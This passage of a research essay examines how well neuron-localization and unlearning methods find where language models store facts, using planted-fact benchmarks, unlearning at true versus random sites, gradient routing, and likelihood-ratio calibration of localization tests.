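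All five methods did much better than chance. But removing one neuron at a time, the method closest to an ordinary ablation test, missed about nine in ten of the planted neurons when 1 per cent of neurons were planted. Chang, Thomason and Jia think the masks did better because they learn to switch off many neurons together. That fits the earlier evidence on backups, since neurons trained together on one sentence may be able to compensate when one of them is removed.

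Some of the misses may not be errors, because some trained neurons might contribute little to the sentence and a method should leave those out. The researchers acknowledge this, and report that recall rose when they planted the sentence in a tenth as many neurons, which probably forced the model to use a larger share of them.

The methods ranked in broadly the same order on planted and natural text. This is some reason to choose a method for pretrained models by its performance on planted ones, though it doesn't show that the error rates carry over.

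### Neurons shared between passages

The masks erased the target passage best but also did the most damage to other passages. In Pythia 6.9B, Hard Concrete cut accuracy by 57.7 points on the target and by 14.7 on the others. In GPT-2 XL, the damage affected passages similar to the target. Switching off the neurons for one postal address hurt the recall of other addresses, and the same happened among quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible.

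When the method picks the same neurons for related passages, either it picked the wrong neurons or the model really does use the same ones for both. Researchers can't tell which from natural text because they don't know where the model stores it. They could settle the question by planting two related passages in separate sets of neurons and checking whether the method identifies the separate sets. The benchmark couldn't test this because each of its models contained only one planted sentence.

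Memorised passages may also be stored differently from facts. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) argues that verbatim memory of a paragraph, unlike knowledge of a single fact, has no single encoding and depends on many triggers throughout the text. When Chang, Thomason and Jia used integrated gradients to pick neurons, removing a small share from each of 47 layers erased more of a passage than removing the same number from almost any one layer. Poor specificity on memorised passages is therefore only weak evidence that a search for where a model stores France's capital would also pick up where it stores Italy's.

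### Forgetting works at the wrong site

Many unlearning methods, which aim to make a model forget chosen information, first locate the information and then train only the weights at that site. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether successful forgetting proves that the location was correct, using Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B with 4,000 questions about invented authors.

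They first compared three published localization methods with a random choice of neurons, changing 10 per cent of the MLP neurons' output weights each time. The random choice did at least as well overall. The localization methods might simply have picked the wrong neurons, so the researchers built models in which they knew the right ones:

1. Train a model on 90 per cent of the questions, using all its weights. This "clean" model has not seen the other 10 per cent.
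2. Pick 10 per cent of the neurons at random and train only their output weights on the remaining questions.
3. Make the model forget those questions by training either the same output weights or those of a different random 10 per cent.

To score the result, they measured how much of each answer they had to supply before the model could complete the rest. They then mixed the weights from before and after unlearning in different proportions, and calculated how much the model forgot at each level of damage to the answers it should keep. A higher score in the table means a better trade-off.

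| Unlearning method | Llama: true site | Llama: random site | OLMo: true site | OLMo: random site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss on the answers (WGA) | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Treat the answers as bad examples (NPO) | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Prefer "I don't know" (DPO) | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| Scramble the internal activity (RMU) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

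None of the differences between the true site and the random site was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3), and the random site did better in half of the comparisons. If forgetting succeeds equally often at true and false sites, its likelihood ratio is one, so a researcher who makes a model forget France's capital by training layer 5 learns nothing about whether layer 5 stored it.

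Lee and colleagues then trained each site to make the output of every MLP layer match the clean model's, a more direct target than the model's answers. The random site could reproduce those outputs about as well as the true one, so even restoring normal internal activity does not prove that the experimenter has changed the right weights.

But a different kind of removal would identify the site perfectly in these models. The trained model differs from the clean one only in the output weights chosen in step 2, so restoring those weights to their earlier values recovers the clean model exactly, while restoring any others changes nothing. The result therefore undermines removal by further training, which can add a new mechanism that suppresses the answer, but not tests that only take away what the original training added.

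The experiment has limits. Ten per cent of the neurons in a large model have a lot of capacity to learn to bypass the stored answer, and a random rank-one piece might not have enough. The researchers are also unsure whether the result holds for models that learned the facts with all their weights.

Damage to other knowledge is just as hard to interpret. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models with more disentangled representations consistently forgot the target with less harm to other knowledge. An unlearning method may therefore do a lot of damage even at the right site, because the fact shares structure with other knowledge there.

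### Steering a fact into reserved weights

Planting a fact in an otherwise frozen model is quick, but it is a poor imitation of pretraining, in which all the weights keep changing in response to other text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to control where a model learns something during ordinary training. Applied to individual weights, the update after a document $z$ becomes

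$$\theta_i' = \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(z)\, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $m_i(z)$ is usually 1 if the document may change weight $i$ and 0 if it may not. The experimenter chooses the masks by labelling the documents. Masks can also block the gradient at a layer's output, which keeps it from reaching whatever produced that output. The masks leave the layer's activity unchanged, so the whole network still takes part in predicting the text, although only the reserved part learns from it.

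Reserving part of a network for a fact controls where the fact is stored only as well as the documents are labeled. If some documents that teach the fact have no label, training on them can store it in the rest of the network. To find out how much has leaked, a researcher could ablate the reserved part and compare the model with one that never saw the documents. If nothing has leaked, the two models should do equally badly on the fact and need about the same amount of training to learn it. If the ablated model learns the fact from 5 examples and the other needs 50, something useful remains outside the reserved part, though it may only help the model retrieve the fact rather than store it.

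Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, used this kind of masking to test unlearning methods. They credit the idea to the work on gradient routing and to Shilov and colleagues (2025), who proposed in *Beyond Data Filtering* that developers localize knowledge so that they can remove a capability later. They took the personal details of 1,200 fictional people from an existing synthetic dataset, divided the people into six groups, and assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the weights in most of the network. Texts about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while the ordinary text mixed in could change all the weights. The models had 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

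The researchers then used unlearning methods to make the models forget three of the groups, and checked whether the methods had changed the right weights. They measured the probability that a weight from the true site has a higher change score than a weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best published method scored 0.515, although it was very good at stopping the model from giving the addresses. A version that could change only the weights at the true site scored 0.915.

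Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the forgetting lasted. They trained each model on questions about other people whose details it had memorised, then asked 200 times for the details of each of 100 people it had been made to forget. The method that used the known storage site resulted in the fewest leaked email addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licences, it did no better than the best published method, and in the larger model another method resulted in no leaked phone numbers.

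This partly conflicts with Lee and colleagues, who found no benefit from knowing the site, but the two experiments measured different things. Training the wrong weights might hide an answer while leaving the fact stored in the model, where later training could expose it again. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. It reports that existing unlearning methods barely changed the weight vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppressed them when the model ran, whereas ablating the vectors removed the knowledge. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, likewise find that the choice of localization method strongly affects unlearning and editing.

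Forgetting that lasts may therefore be better evidence of location than forgetting alone. But in *LACUNA*, the method given the true site also used a different training objective from the other methods, which could explain some of its advantage. A fairer test would use the same objective at the true site and at random sites of the same size, as Lee and colleagues did, and then try to restore the forgotten answers. This would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for lasting removal.

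### From error rates to belief in a site

When 1 per cent of neurons are planted in Pythia 2.8B, 100 of every 10,000 belong to the site. Hard Concrete selects 100, of which about 34 are right and 66 are wrong. Its hit rate is 34 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 66/9,900, or 0.67 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is 51. Even with a ratio this high, a selected neuron has only about a 34 per cent probability of belonging to the site, because the probability for any given neuron was 1 per cent to begin with. For the method that removes one neuron at a time, the probability is about 11 per cent.

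These methods always select the required number of neurons, even for a sentence the model never learned. A calibration study should therefore include models with nothing planted, to check whether a test can give a negative result.

Now suppose a researcher wants to calibrate a test that says yes or no for each layer of a 32-layer model. They plant 200 facts, each in a single random layer, and run the test on every layer for every fact. It is positive at the true layer for 160 of the facts (80 per cent) and at 2 per cent of the other layers. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.02, or 40. For a new fact that is equally likely to be in any layer, a positive result gives

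$$P(\text{stored here} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.80}{0.80 + 31 \times 0.02} = 0.56$$

The result moves the probability from 3 per cent to 56 per cent. A negative result moves it to 0.7 per cent.

This assumes that the other layers are typical of the places where the test could go wrong. Suppose that in a pretrained model three of the other 31 layers route the fact, and that the test is positive at a router half the time. The expected number of false alarms per fact is then $3 \times 0.5 + 28 \times 0.02 = 2.06$, and the probability after a positive result is

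$$\frac{0.80}{0.80 + 2.06} = 0.28$$

Half of the apparent strength of the evidence came from calibrating on easy cases. The planted models need decoys too, such as routers.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni and colleagues trained the last two blocks of each model to answer questions in the right format, using data about 150 other people. Training on the texts about the people to be forgotten never changed these two blocks, so a good test of storage should come out negative there, even though disturbing those blocks would probably ruin the answers.

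The number of control sites also limits how strong the evidence can be. A test that gives no false alarms at 100 control sites could still have a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, since a test with that rate would get through 100 sites without an error about 5 per cent of the time. With a hit rate of 80 per cent, the researcher could claim a likelihood ratio of about 27, even though the observed rates would give an infinite one.

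### Planted facts may be easier to find

The main doubt about all these error rates is that a planted fact may be stored more compactly than one learned naturally. The experimenter confines it to a small set of weights, whereas pretraining can spread a fact over any weights that help. Boglioni and colleagues accept that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized. If the layer test's hit rate fell to 40 per cent for natural facts and its false-alarm rate rose to 6 per cent, a positive result would raise the probability that the layer stores the fact to only 18 per cent, even without routers.

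Random placement could also make planted facts harder to find than natural ones. Both benchmarks scatter the site across neurons in every layer or across individual weights in most of the network. A natural fact might use more weights but keep them in a few neighbouring layers or a few key–value pairs. Researchers therefore can't assume that success rates on planted facts always overstate how well a method finds natural ones.

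The planted text should at least resemble natural text. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal and colleagues, 2025), a paper on isolating memorised text during training, shows how to vary this resemblance. In one setting, a small model was trained on 100 ordinary children's stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 stories that appeared once. In another, the repeated stories had random strings of tokens attached. *Memorization Sinks* warns that these strings may be less representative of the documents that language models memorise. A method calibrated only on such strings could look better or worse than it is.

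A study could check compactness directly by teaching the same invented facts with and without a planted site:

1. Start several runs from one checkpoint and give them the same ordinary text. Mix in documents about the facts, with varied wording and at several frequencies.
2. In one run, let those documents change only the planted weights. In another, let them change every weight. In a third, replace them with documents that mention the same subjects and objects but never link them.
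3. For each fact, copy weights from a run that learned it into the run that didn't, starting with those that help the answer most. Record the smallest share of the weights that restores 90 per cent of the normal accuracy.
4. Compare the shares. If a planted fact needs 1 per cent of the weights and a naturally learned one needs 20 per cent, repeat the planting with larger sites until the two match, and take the error rates from the matched models.

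As in the search for key–value pairs, the researcher should choose the weights in step 3 with some phrasings and measure accuracy with others. The researcher should also compare how the weights are distributed over layers, since two facts can need the same share of the weights but in a very different distribution.

Even in the unrestricted run, the invented facts would only resemble facts learned late in training from a limited number of documents, and France's capital is not such a fact. The error rates would be most trustworthy for pretrained facts that are as frequent as the invented ones and that the model learned at the same point in training.
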